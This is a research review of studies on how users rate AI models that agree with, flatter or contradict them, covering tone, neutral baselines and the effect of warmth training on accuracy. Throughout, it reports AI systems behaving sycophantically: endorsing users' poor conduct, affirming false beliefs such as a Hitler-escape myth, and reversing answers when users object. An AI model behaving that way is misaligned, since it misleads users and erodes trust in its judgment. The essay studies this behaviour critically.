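Some students avoided the harsh reviewer, but most still wanted the reviewer's advice. Other researchers also need to replicate the finding. Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025 after concluding that she had committed research misconduct in other papers, which she denies.

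Switching to a competitor is the closest equivalent users of an AI assistant have to dropping a colleague. A company that looked only at its remaining users' ratings would miss this reaction, because the people who disliked the criticism most might have left.

### Clever critics and likeable colleagues

Criticism can also improve the critic's reputation. In 1983, for her article "Brilliant but Cruel", the psychologist Teresa Amabile edited *New York Times* book reviews to make positive and negative versions. Participants thought the negative reviewers were smarter, according to Progress Focused's *The cruelty incentive* (2023). Critics may know that harshness impresses people, since participants in a related study judged work more negatively when they believed their audience had higher status than they did.

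This is evidence against the second premise. But Amabile's participants read criticism of somebody else's book, so the result may apply better to hired annotators than to users who rate replies about their own plans. Seeming clever also doesn't make a critic right. According to the introduction to *A Festschrift for Teresa Amabile*, Justin Berg has initial evidence that optimism and benevolence may help people judge creative ideas more accurately.

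If a critic seems competent but unpleasant, the critic's overall standing depends on which quality people care about more. Casciaro and Lobo (2008), in *When Competence Is Irrelevant*, used data on working relationships in three organisations to study whom people turn to for help with a task. They argue that people favour the more competent of the colleagues they like, but that competence becomes "virtually irrelevant" when they dislike someone.

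People's stated preferences can differ from how they act. HRZone reports that when Casciaro and Lobo asked employees to choose between a competent but hard-to-like colleague and a likeable but less competent one, most said they would choose the competent one. A user may likewise say she wants an accurate assistant above all, yet keep returning to one she enjoys more.

In *Swiftly judging whom to bring on board*, Derfler-Rozin, Isaakyan and Park (2022) found that people choosing prospective team members from quick impressions gave more weight to expected performance on the task than to expected behaviour toward others. Casciaro and Lobo's results may differ because they studied existing colleagues, whom people had had time to dislike. If so, competence might matter more when a user first picks an assistant than after it has annoyed her a few times.

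Casciaro and Lobo's result would also complicate the sum from the first section, where a credit of 1.7 for accuracy brought a correct disagreement to 5.2. If disliking the assistant cut that credit to a third, the total would be only about 4.1. The user would be penalising the disagreement and also giving less credit for the accuracy that might have made up for it.

### What people expect honesty to cost

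The evidence so far suggests that people should expect to be penalized for honesty. Levine and Cohen (2018), in *You can handle the truth*, tested whether people overestimate this penalty. In one experiment, described by Chicago Booth, participants had to be completely honest with everyone in their lives for three days. In two others, described in UChicago News' *People can afford to be more honest than they think*, people honestly discussed difficult personal questions with someone close to them, or gave that person honest negative feedback. In all three, honesty was more pleasant and did more to bring people closer than participants had predicted.

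Wald et al. (2024) similarly found that people expect conversations about political disagreements to go worse than they do. Kennedy and Pronin's participants judged a president and a senator they had never met, and people may be more forgiving of someone they are talking to.

Abi-Esber, Abel and colleagues looked at criticism from the recipient's side in *“Just Letting You Know…” Underestimating Others’ Desire for Constructive Feedback*. In a pilot study on a university campus, a researcher with lipstick, chocolate or red marker on her face handed out surveys. Of the 155 people who said they had noticed the mark, only four told her.

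Five experiments with 1,984 participants then compared how much people wanted feedback with how much potential critics thought they wanted it. The first used imagined problems at work, such as mispronouncing a client's name or sounding rude in emails, and the second used real mistakes that participants remembered. In the third, students gave real feedback to a friend, roommate or romantic partner on matters such as reckless driving or unwashed dishes. The fourth used only remembered mistakes that nobody had pointed out. In the fifth, one student gave another feedback on a practice speech before a contest with a $50 prize.

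| Situation | Critics' estimate of the desire for feedback | Recipients' own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined problems at work | 6.16 | 7.66 |
| Remembered mistakes | 5.43 | 7.28 |
| Friends, roommates and partners | 5.18 | 6.98 |
| Remembered mistakes nobody pointed out | 4.21 | 7.80 |
| Speech contest | 5.24 | 7.25 |

In every experiment, recipients wanted feedback more than critics thought they did. Among the friends, roommates and partners, 86% of recipients said they would choose to get the feedback, but only 48% of critics said they would choose to give it.

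The critics erred mainly by underestimating how useful the feedback would be. In the fourth experiment, some critics first imagined making the same mistake themselves, which raised their average estimate from 4.21 to 5.75. Others imagined someone else delivering the feedback, and they averaged 5.06, so the critics' own awkwardness seems to explain only part of the gap.

Wanting feedback in advance is easy, but the speakers in the contest also valued it afterwards. Their average rating of its value rose from 7.24 before the contest to 7.55 after it, and they felt less discomfort than they had predicted. Speakers who received more specific suggestions also tended to improve more, while the number of negative comments had no clear relationship with improvement. The feedback was fairly gentle, however. A typical speaker heard between five and six positive comments and about four negative ones.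 (Gino is also an author of this paper, but it credits her only with a supporting role in developing the ideas and writing.)

These results show that people overestimate how much others will penalize honesty, but some penalty could still exist. Levine and Cohen compared honest conversations with how people had expected them to go, and Abi-Esber and colleagues compared recipients' wishes for feedback with critics' guesses about those wishes. Neither comparison shows whether a critic would have received a better rating for saying something pleasant. A speaker could be glad to hear that she says "like" too often and still prefer a partner who only praised her.

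### When criticism is welcome

Much of the remaining conflict arises because the studies examined different kinds of criticism. Abi-Esber and colleagues chose problems that the recipient had not noticed, could fix and would benefit from fixing. A participant who loses a random drawing can do nothing with the news, and a student whose story gets a low creativity score has reason to feel judged. At least four conditions seem to matter, although no single experiment here varied all of them.

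People take criticism better when they have asked for it, or would have if given the choice. Some people ask more often than others. Finkelstein and Fishbach (2011), in *Tell Me What I Did Wrong*, found that experts seek negative feedback and respond to it. The user with the meal-box plan invited criticism by asking for an opinion, unless she was really hoping for encouragement. But someone who asks an assistant to shorten an essay has not asked whether its argument is wrong.

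Criticism also needs to be useful. Le and Chopik (2025), in *Harnessing the benefits of honesty*, distinguish feedback that helps people grow from honesty that causes unnecessary harm, such as telling someone that you dislike their gift or their cooking. An assistant can often make its criticism useful by suggesting a fix, such as following "You will lose $4 on every box" with a suggested price of $36. That advice is of little use if the user has already signed a two-year contract to sell at $30.

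The threat to a user's self-image is harder to predict. Pointing out a flaw in the plan for which she left her job may threaten it much more than pointing out a typing error. But in the imagined work situations, people wanted to hear about more serious faults, such as asking questions aggressively, almost as much as about minor ones, such as a stained shirt (7.55 against 7.78). They were only imagining the criticism, which probably made it easier to accept.

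The critic's position may also affect how threatening criticism feels. HCAMag's *How negative feedback stifles creativity* reports a study in which employees did less creative work after criticism from seniors or peers, but more after criticism from junior staff. If users see an assistant as a junior helper, they may find its criticism easier to take than a manager's. But they might also resent being corrected by a tool. Chats are usually private, so users don't lose face in front of others.

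Chats usually don't meet the fourth condition, an existing relationship. Levine and Cohen's feedback experiment involved people who were already close. In the imagined work situations, both critics and recipients reported a greater desire for feedback when they pictured a close friend than a stranger. Le et al. (2025), in *Expressed and perceived honesty benefits relationships even when couples are not accurate*, studied couples, who have a shared history and good reason to continue after an awkward conversation. But a relationship doesn't always protect critics, since the employees in the food-processing company had relationships with theirs and still dropped them when they could.

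A user can stop using an assistant more easily than an employee can stop working with a colleague, whom the employee may still see the next day. Users may also rate a reply within seconds of reading it, whereas the speakers in the contest had already used their partners' advice when they gave their final opinion of it.

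## Rude, cold or merely disagreeing: what users mark down in an AI assistant

Research on human critics offers several reasons why a user might think less of an assistant that contradicts her, but it does not show whether she is reacting to the disagreement or the tone. Separating the two requires experiments that vary an assistant's opinion and tone independently. In the experiments that come closest to this, people rated a disagreeing assistant lower than an agreeing one even when the tone was the same. Coldness lowered ratings in some experiments but not others, and hardly any have tested open rudeness.

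### Same tone, different opinion

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, by Cheng and colleagues, reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. The first two used stories from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose four in which the forum had blamed the writer but OpenAI's GPT-4o had taken the writer's side. Participants imagined being the writer and read either a sycophantic reply, which endorsed what they had done, or a non-sycophantic one, which agreed with the forum. In the third experiment, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic assistant.

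Participants in all three experiments rated the sycophantic replies 0.46 to 0.90 points better on a seven-point scale. In the first and third, they trusted the sycophantic assistant 6–9% more, and their stated willingness to return to it was about 13% higher. The trust questionnaire covered ability and integrity separately, and the non-sycophantic assistant scored lower on both. This supports the second premise, since participants seem to have taken disapproval as a sign of a flaw in the assistant's judgment as well as its character.

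The first experiment also varied the tone. Some participants read a warm, informal reply, and others read a neutral, machine-like one. Tone did not significantly affect rated quality, participants' willingness to return or their trust in the assistant's ability, and it did not significantly change the sycophantic reply's advantage on any of these measures. The one exception was trust in the assistant's integrity, which sycophancy raised less when the reply was warm.

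That result makes it unlikely that people prefer sycophantic replies only for their friendly tone, but tone may still matter. The estimate for integrity had a margin of error of almost ±0.6 points. If the margin for quality was similar, the experiment could have missed an effect of tone nearly as large as the 0.64-point gap it found between sycophantic and non-sycophantic replies.

In the second experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply, although an AI had written every reply. People rated the supposedly human replies higher, but sycophancy raised ratings in this experiment too. Reactions to human critics therefore seem to carry over to assistants, at least in direction.

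However, as well as disagreeing, the non-sycophantic replies criticized participants' conduct by telling them they had treated someone badly. The experiments also had no neutral reply for comparison, partly because participants often took attempts at neutrality as quiet approval. The results therefore can't separate a penalty for non-sycophantic replies from a bonus for sycophantic ones.

Disagreement about a public issue is less personal. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) had 1,000 people in the United Kingdom discuss a topic, such as space exploration or higher taxes on the rich, with a version of OpenAI's GPT-5 for three to five minutes. They randomly assigned the assistant to argue for or against the proposal and to behave like an extrovert or an introvert. Because they had already measured each participant's opinion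 and personality, they could compare the effect of sharing the assistant's opinion with the effect of sharing its personality.

| Participants' rating of the assistant | Effect of a shared opinion | Effect of a shared personality |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | 0.19 | −0.06 |
| Trust | 0.22 | −0.07 |
| Satisfaction | 0.16 | −0.05 |

Participants clearly preferred an assistant that shared their opinion, though the effect was modest (0.22 standard deviations). They also found it warmer. An assistant that argued against them therefore scored lower on both of the main dimensions of social judgment, even though the topic did not reflect on their own conduct.

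Participants rated the extroverted assistant as warmer than the introverted one (3.42 against 3.03 on a five-point scale), but not as significantly more competent, trustworthy or satisfying. This suggests that an assistant can seem warmer without gaining much in the other ratings, though the evidence about tone is only indirect because a livelier manner isn't necessarily a kinder one.

Eder and colleagues also found that participants judged an assistant more persuasive if it agreed with them, yet changed their opinions more after talking to one that did not. Part of the difference in opinion change may be a statistical artefact, because people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time, which looks like movement toward the opposing side. But if the effect is real, users give low ratings to conversations that changed their minds.

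### When agreement seems insincere

If people simply liked agreement, it should help a friendly assistant as much as a reserved one. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2025) tested this with 224 people, who each discussed self-driving cars with one of four chatbots. Two chatbots began with a balanced view and gradually moved toward the participant's, while the other two stayed balanced. In each pair, one used warm, enthusiastic language and the other was neutral and detached. Participants then rated how authentic their chatbot seemed, answering questions such as whether it was pretending in order to please them.

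| Average authenticity (1 to 7) | Stayed balanced | Moved toward the user's view |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly chatbot | 4.03 | 3.55 |
| Less friendly chatbot | 3.71 | 4.09 |

Agreeing with users made the friendly chatbot seem less authentic and the less friendly one seem more authentic. Trust followed the same pattern, according to a statistical model in which friendliness and agreement affect trust through perceived authenticity. One participant who had talked to a friendly, sycophantic chatbot compared it to a "yes man" whom nobody takes seriously.

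Diagnosticity, or how well an assistant's agreement distinguishes sound opinions from unsound ones, could explain the pattern. Suppose a reserved assistant agrees with 80% of sound opinions and 30% of unsound ones. Its agreement multiplies the odds that an opinion is sound by about 2.7. If an effusive assistant agrees with 98% of sound opinions and 95% of unsound ones, its agreement multiplies the odds by only 1.03. A user who suspects that she has the effusive kind learns almost nothing from its praise, and may resent it for presenting that praise as informative.

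Participants also felt less irritated and looked for flaws less when the chatbot moved toward their view, whatever its tone, and this was associated with more trust in its abilities. So agreement can raise trust by reducing irritation, but it can also lower trust by making users suspicious. Which effect is larger may depend on how obvious the agreement is.

Sun and Wang found small differences, and their participants were only slightly more likely to notice a chatbot adapting to them when it was doing so (4.58 against 4.01 on a seven-point scale). The experiment also compared agreement only with balance. None of the chatbots took the opposite side or told anyone they had behaved badly, so it cannot show that people would trust a friendly flatterer less than a friendly critic. The result does fit the exception in the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, where warmth reduced the extra trust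 people placed in a sycophantic assistant's integrity.

### Coldness without disagreement

The user with the meal-box plan might dislike a reply of just two cost figures and a minus sign, even if the figures were good news. In *Mind the Style*, Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2026) studied a task in which the assistant had no reason to disagree. They asked 312 people to find an embassy on a map using a chatbot's directions along a fixed route. One version of the chatbot was warm, polite and encouraging, and the other was brief and avoided pleasantries.

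Satisfaction with the conversation averaged 101.87 for the friendly version and 95.86 for the direct one, on a scale from 19 to 133. Coldness alone can lower ratings, although tone accounted for only about 3% of the variation in satisfaction. Participants did not find the friendly version significantly more helpful or natural, so a study that measured only helpfulness would have found no significant difference.

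About 76% of the people who used the friendly chatbot found the embassy, compared with 62% of those who used the direct one. Nobody learned during the study whether their answer was correct, but feeling lost may have made some people less satisfied. The friendly chatbot also repeated instructions when someone seemed confused and sometimes mentioned nearby landmarks, so users may have preferred it partly because it gave more help, not just because of its warm tone.

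### Rudeness and refusal

Few experiments have tested open rudeness by an assistant built on a modern language model. Developers have little reason to release a rude one, and Ludlage (2026) points out in the bachelor's thesis *Does it matter who is rude?* that researchers have mostly studied positive reactions to chatbots, such as trust and engagement. Ludlage had 104 people chat for about four minutes with a polite or an impolite version of OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. Some participants expected a chatbot, and others thought they were talking to another person.

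Rudeness made people angrier whether they knew they were talking to a chatbot or thought they were talking to a human, but the increase was smaller with the chatbot. On a five-point scale, average anger was 1.49 with the polite chatbot and 2.64 with the rude one, a difference of about 1.2 points. Among people who thought their partner was human, the difference was about 2.1 points. Several people who knew it was a chatbot found its rudeness funny. Studies of rude humans may therefore overstate how much users would punish a rude assistant.

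The thesis can't show how much of the anger was due to tone, because the impolite version also challenged what people said, while the polite version kept to light conversation. Ludlage had instructed the impolite version to do this as well as to be dismissive, expecting rudeness to be convincing only if there was some conflict. Ludlage also measured emotions, not ratings of the chatbot, and some of the people who were amused might have rated the rude version quite highly. A cleaner test would need four assistants, a polite and a rude one that agree and a polite and a rude one that disagree, and would ask people to score each reply.

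Research on robots that refuse orders is a little closer to such a test, although refusing is different from disagreeing. It draws on the idea of face threat, the degree to which a remark threatens the listener's wish for respect. Jackson, Williams and Smith (2020), in *Exploring the Role of Gender in Perceptions of Robotic Noncompliance*, summarise earlier work on robots that rejected improper commands. When the force of the refusal did not match the seriousness of the command, people could find the robot inappropriately harsh and like it less. Mott, Fanganello and Williams (2024) note that people expect a robot's response to bad behaviour to be proportionate.

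If users expect the same of assistants, the right degree of politeness depends on how serious the problem is. "This plan will ruin you" would be too harsh for a spelling mistake but might be acceptable for a plan that loses money on every sale. People who give a robot an improper order have some reason to expect a refusal, but the user who pasted in her business plan has done nothing wrong and may see less justification for a harsh answer.

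### Would kinder criticism be enough?

An obvious objection to this argument is that assistants don't need to agree with people, only to criticise them kindly. The second assistant could have written, "You've put a lot of work into this and I'd like it to succeed. At the moment every box loses $4, so let's start with the price." This gives her the same information about her costs as the blunt version, and she would probably like it better.

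However, the flattering assistant can be kind too. If a warm tone adds half a point to both the honest reply and the flattering one, the flattering reply still scores higher, and users would still choose it in a pairwise comparison. Kindness can close the gap only if it raises the honest reply's score more than the flattering reply's.

Evidence is mixed on whether a friendly tone makes users more accepting of disagreement. Sun and Wang's experiment suggests it does, since friendliness made the balanced chatbot seem more authentic and the agreeing one less so. Some participants praised a friendly chatbot for acknowledging their opinion before offering another. But Cheng and colleagues found no significant evidence that a warm tone narrowed the gap in rated quality between agreeing and disagreeing replies. The replies in their study addressed the participant's own behaviour in a quarrel, where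 kind wording may soften the judgment less than in a discussion of self-driving cars.

Naveed and Fain's participants found the accuracy-first assistant less respectful despite its respectful wording. In the experiments by John and colleagues, expressing sympathy did little to help the messengers, but evidence of good intentions helped more. An offer to help fix the price might therefore do more for a critical assistant than a compliment would, but none of the chatbot experiments here varied offers of help and compliments separately.

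Kindness is still worthwhile because it may win back whatever marks an assistant loses for being cold, and a less upset user may be more likely to read as far as the number that matters. But it probably can't win back all the marks lost for disagreeing.

### A warm sentence and a warm model

Someone editing a single reply can easily make its criticism kinder by changing the wording and leaving the facts alone. But nobody edits an assistant's replies in millions of conversations, so developers usually train the assistant to be kind. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) found that such training can change the content of a model's replies as well as their tone.

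Researchers took 3,667 ChatGPT replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite each one to be warmer, telling it to keep the exact meaning and accuracy. They trained five models on the rewritten replies and compared each with its original version on questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models gave wrong answers between 4% and 35% of the time, depending on the task. Training for warmth raised the error rate by an average of 7.4 percentage points.

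The increase was largest for medical questions, at 8.6 points, and smallest for trivia, at 4.9. It also depended on what else the user wrote.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by the warm model (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and an expression of admiration for the model | 5.2 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a false belief about the answer | 11.0 |
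| The question, a false belief and an expression of emotion | 12.1 |

The warm models were therefore least reliable when being accurate meant contradicting a user, particularly one who was upset. Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026), in *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes*, give the example of a user who believed that Hitler had escaped to Argentina. The original model corrected the user, replying that Hitler had died in Berlin. The warm model called the subject intriguing, replied that many people believed in the escape, and claimed that declassified documents supported the idea.

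Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether any retraining would have had the same effect. They trained three of the models on replies rewritten to be cold, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models made anywhere from 3 points more errors than the originals to 13 points fewer, so warmth seems to be the cause, although the warm and cold replies may have differed in other ways. The warm models also wrote shorter answers, but this explained little of the difference.

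Nearly all the warm models did as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. A company that relied on those tests could conclude that it had changed only the model's tone.

The models became less accurate even though the training examples were all warm sentences meant to keep their original meaning. This can happen because training adjusts a model's internal numbers to make text like the examples more likely, and those adjustments also affect its answers to other questions. The models had earlier learned from human writing, in which people who are being warm often soften bad news or avoid contradicting each other. Training them to be warmer may therefore also strengthen some of those habits. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest this as one possibility. Another is that earlier training on human preferences had already taught the models to favour warmth over correctness.

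Developers can also tell a model to be warm without retraining it, using a standing instruction that it reads before every conversation. Ibrahim and colleagues found that such instructions could also make answers less accurate, but the effects were generally weaker than those of retraining and varied more between models. In one model, accuracy fell by up to 14 points when users stated false beliefs.

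All five models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at combining warmth with accuracy. The training method was also simpler than what large companies use. Ibrahim and colleagues propose training on examples of people who disagree warmly, such as skilled therapists, but nobody yet knows how well that would work. Their results show that training a model to be kind may not keep it truthful by default, but they do not rule out a model that is both.

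If users mark an assistant down for being cold, a developer might train it to be warmer and see its ratings improve. Some of the improvement could come from better manners and some from contradicting people less often, but the developer couldn't tell from the ratings alone how much came from each. In the meal box example, a model trained for warmth might leave out the $4, which the edited reply would still mention.

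### Users who notice

People can resent sycophancy only if they notice it, and they often do not. According to Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues rated the sycophantic and non-sycophantic assistants equally objective. One reason may be that sycophantic replies often sound neutral. When a user asked about having spent two years pretending to a girlfriend to be unemployed, a model called this "unconventional" and attributed it to a genuine wish to understand the relationship. Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, said users know that models flatter people. They may still fail to recognise flattery in a particular reply.

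Some users do notice when an assistant is sycophantic. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments written in the second half of 2025 on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Some users grew suspicious when the assistant began by calling every question brilliant, or noticed that it reversed its answer when they rephrased a question or objected. Others gave the same prompt to a competing assistant and found it more critical. One person who relied on ChatGPT for a startup deliberately suggested weak business ideas and reported that it supported them all.

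Users who noticed the flattery often stopped trusting the assistant's praise, including any they had earned. One described losing all motivation for a project after concluding that the assistant's encouragement had been flattery. Many wrote standing instructions for ChatGPT to challenge them, and some switched to a competitor or stopped asking for personal advice.

Other users valued the same behaviour. People dealing with trauma, low self-esteem or isolation described validation as a source of support, and some said it had saved their lives. Noshin and colleagues estimate that about 9.5% of the discussion expressed negative feelings about sycophancy or related behaviour and about 10% expressed positive ones. They used word lists to make these estimates and had searched specifically for posts about flattery and agreement, so the figures don't measure how common either reaction is among users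 in general. Some people on the forum also complained that ChatGPT was cold.

People who dislike flattery may be missing from the ratings. Hobbs, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *I had nobody to turn to*, surveyed 73 people, 60 of them LGBTQ+, about using chatbots for advice on health and relationships. The LGBTQ+ respondents were less likely to have used one, and worries about sycophancy were among their reasons. The survey is small, but people who avoid chatbots for this reason don't rate their replies.

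Users who stay with an assistant may not mark down its compliments. One user in the collection by Noshin and colleagues had learned to skip them and go straight to the answer. If that user gave a useful answer a thumbs-up, the rating would also count in favor of the compliments.

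## A penalty for disagreement or a bonus for agreement

Even when the tone stays the same, people rate agreeing assistants above disagreeing ones. The results of the two most detailed experiments that also included a neutral assistant seem to conflict on whether this gap is a penalty for disagreement or a bonus for agreement. In one, people rated an assistant that challenged them more than half a point below the neutral one on a five-point scale, and rated a flattering assistant no higher than neutral. In the other, people preferred a flattering assistant to a carefully neutral one. Much of the conflict arises because the teams defined "neutral" differently.

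### Why two groups are not enough

Let A, N and D be the average ratings of an agreeing, a neutral and a disagreeing assistant. The penalty for disagreement is N − D and the bonus for agreement is A − N. Their sum is A − D, which doesn't depend on N. An experiment that compares only agreement with disagreement can therefore measure the whole gap precisely, but it can't show how much is penalty and how much is bonus, even with more participants.

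The quantity that matters here is how far the penalty exceeds the bonus:

penalty − bonus = (N − D) − (A − N) = 2N − A − D

Both the penalty and the bonus are measured from the neutral point, N, so an error in N is doubled in the difference between them. If a supposedly neutral assistant gains 0.2 points by flattering people slightly, the penalty looks 0.2 points too large and the bonus 0.2 points too small, which puts the difference off by 0.4 points.

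*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* compared replies that took people's side in a quarrel with replies that blamed them. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence flatters users into bad behavior* describes the blaming reply as "a neutral response that challenged their behavior". A reader who takes "neutral" literally would count the whole gap in rated quality as a bonus for flattery, when some of it could be a penalty for blame.

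### A penalty with no bonus

Naveed and Fain had 200 people in the United States discuss three proposals with an assistant: stronger content moderation on social media, a standard four-day workweek and a ban on single-use plastics. The assistants all ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini and differed only in their standing instructions. The default assistant had none. The accuracy-first assistant had instructions to challenge mistakes and to hold its position unless the user gave it a real reason to change. The mildly sycophantic assistant had to agree first and raise any doubts gently, and the strongly sycophantic one could never tell users they were wrong.

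After each discussion, participants used five-point scales to rate how respectfully the assistant had treated their viewpoint, how much they trusted its information and reasoning, and how satisfied they were. The accuracy-first assistant scored 0.78 points below the default on respect, 0.64 below it on satisfaction and 0.52 below it on trust. Neither sycophantic assistant scored significantly above the default on any measure. Both scored slightly below it on satisfaction, the mild one by 0.17 points and the strong one by 0.12, but these differences could be due to chance.

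With the default as the neutral point, users penalized disagreement but gave no bonus for agreement. However, the scale left little room for a bonus. Average satisfaction with the default was 4.41 out of 5, so even top marks from everyone would have put a sycophantic assistant only 0.59 points ahead, less than the 0.64-point penalty. Trust in the default averaged 4.26, which left a little more room.

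The default assistant was also far from neutral. It agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on the questions mentioned earlier and 79.9% of the time on another set. The accuracy-first assistant agreed 54.8% of the time on the first set. In a different test, Naveed and Fain asked each assistant for feedback on arguments, poems and mathematical work, with and without a remark that the user liked the piece. Excluding ties, the default's feedback was more positive with the remark in about 95% of comparisons, compared with 65% for the accuracy-first assistant and 90% for the strongly sycophantic one. The default was at least as sycophantic on this test as the assistants instructed to flatter, so it is not surprising that they earned no bonus over it.

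*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI (2026)* gives an example of this tendency to agree. A chatbot will probably say yes whether a user asks if movies are getting longer or if they are getting shorter.

The missing bonus is still informative because the strongly sycophantic assistant was much more sycophantic than the default in other tests. It accepted the user's framing of a problem in 72% of replies, compared with 50% for the default. When Naveed and Fain described the same quarrel from both sides, it cleared both parties of blame 63% of the time, compared with 25% for the default. If people wanted as much agreement as they could get, they should have liked it better. The bonus may level off once an assistant agrees most of the time. But these figures come from standard test questions, not the participants' own conversations, and the assistants may have differed less when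 discussing plastic bags.

Some of the penalty could be for tone, since the accuracy-first assistant also had instructions to skip unnecessary praise and be brief. People's dislike of the assistant did not make them leave. They exchanged about as many messages with it as with the default (3.57 and 3.38 rounds per discussion), although they were being paid to take part.

The ratings come only from the discussions of public issues, so they don't measure how people react to criticism of their own work. In a separate study, 198 people each wrote two emails, one about a wrong delivery and one about noisy neighbours, and revised them using an assistant's feedback. Those with the accuracy-first assistant added about 15 words per email, compared with 9 for those with the default. The final emails were similar in quality with either assistant. The user with the meal-box plan is more like these email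 writers than like someone debating the four-day week, and she may have more reason to resent the criticism.

### A bonus over a neutral assistant

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports five studies in which 3,075 participants brought their own problems to an assistant based on GPT-4o. Lujain Ibrahim, who also led the work on warmth training, and her colleagues took more care with the neutral assistant. Because GPT-4o tends to agree even without instructions, they had it write an ordinary reply and then ran a second step to delete any validation or affirmation.

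Two of the studies also included a challenging assistant. It had the same instructions as the neutral one, plus a hidden earlier exchange in which a user asked it to point out contradictions and flaws in reasoning. The sycophantic assistant had instructions to agree with users and support their views. All three assistants had the same instructions on tone.

One study compared only the sycophantic and neutral assistants, so it measured the bonus directly. In it, 391 people discussed a personal situation with one of the two and rated the support they got.

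| Type of support | Advantage of the sycophantic assistant over the neutral one (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Esteem (validation, recognition of strengths) | 0.73 |
| Emotional (understanding and care) | 0.54 |
| Certainty about what to do next | 0.39 |
| Informational (practical advice, new perspectives) | 0.07, not significant |

So people gave a clear bonus, but they gave it because they felt supported, not because the advice was better. But another 228 people had told Ibrahim and colleagues that emotional and esteem support was much more important from someone close to them than from an AI system. People apparently reward an assistant for something they say they mostly look for elsewhere.

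The appeal of a sycophantic assistant might soon wear off after a first conversation. To test this, Ibrahim and colleagues ran a three-week study with 1,364 people, some of whom used no assistant. The others had up to twelve conversations with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant and rated each conversation. People with the sycophantic assistant felt more understood than people with the neutral or challenging one. They also found the conversations more helpful, felt better afterwards and were more inclined to act on the advice.

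Feeling understood was the only rating that rose over the three weeks. It rose for both the sycophantic and the neutral assistant, but faster for the sycophantic one, even though neither could remember earlier conversations. This is some evidence that praise doesn't lose its value as it becomes common, at least over a dozen conversations.

The study is less informative about the penalty. The sycophantic assistant left people more certain of their views than the challenging one, but not significantly more certain than the neutral one. Being challenged might lower certainty, but these comparisons don't test the neutral assistant against the challenging one. People also did not abandon the challenging assistant in unusual numbers. About 16% of those who had an assistant missed at least one session, with no significant difference between the three assistants. But a bonus payment for completing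 every session gave them a reason to stay that ordinary users don't have.

### What 500 choices can show

In the last study, 500 people had three exchanges with each of the three assistants, which were named Model A, B and C. They then chose the one they most wanted to keep talking to, and 273 (54.6%) chose the sycophantic assistant. The paper's test statistic fits only one split of the other 227 choices, 125 and 102 (25.0% and 20.4%).

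The sycophantic assistant therefore led the runner-up by almost 30 percentage points, while the neutral and challenging assistants were less than five points apart, a gap that chance alone could produce. This looks like a large bonus for agreement and hardly any penalty for disagreement, because a heavy penalty should have put the neutral assistant far ahead of the challenging one.

First choices can hide a penalty, though. If all 273 people who chose the sycophantic assistant had ranked the neutral one second and the challenging one last, the neutral assistant would have won at least 75% of a vote between only those two. If all 273 had ranked the challenging one second, the neutral assistant would have won at most 25%, with the same first choices. A full ranking from each person would show which case is closer to the truth, and would be more useful here than the 54.6%.

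The reasons people gave for their choice fit the ratings in the other studies. Those who chose the sycophantic assistant were more likely than those who chose the challenging one to say that their choice understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging assistant were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. So some people do reward an assistant for challenging them, but averaging over all users hides this.

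Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that offering a choice of styles does not remove the preference for sycophancy, and that companies will have to change the models themselves. The evidence supports this for the majority, who picked the sycophantic assistant even though they had just tried two alternatives. But 45% picked something else, so offering a choice would give many users a less flattering assistant than a sycophantic default would. Participants also chose without labels or warnings. They didn't know, for example, that people who used the sycophantic assistant for three weeks became less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people who used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). No one has yet tested whether a warning about this would change users' choices.

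In these studies, "sycophantic" also covers more than unwarranted praise. The assistant affirmed people's views whether or not they were sound, and some of them must have been. If the meal boxes had cost $24 to make and deliver, praise for the plan's economics would have been accurate. Part of the measured bonus may be for harmless agreement like this.

### Political arguments and a chat about pets

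Politics is a harder test, because people already suspect their opponents of bias. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 people. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the design. In the first experiment, 1,083 people talked to GPT-4o. Three groups discussed gun control, each with a different chatbot: one validated their view, one questioned it, and one had no special instructions. A fourth group talked about owning cats and dogs. The second experiment repeated this with GPT-5 and the topics of abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

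For political attitudes, the chat about pets is a good neutral baseline because it gives people no reason to change their minds about guns. Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, reports that, compared with the pet conversation, the validating chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and the disagreeable one made them 2.28 points less extreme. The two effects were similar in size. Without the pet group, the study would have found a gap of about five points between the two chatbots, with no way to tell how much of it came from each.

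The same conversation is a poor baseline for enjoyment because many people would rather talk about their dog than about abortion, whichever side the chatbot takes. If they enjoyed the pet chat most, both political chatbots would seem to be penalized for their stance, even though the subject caused the lower ratings.

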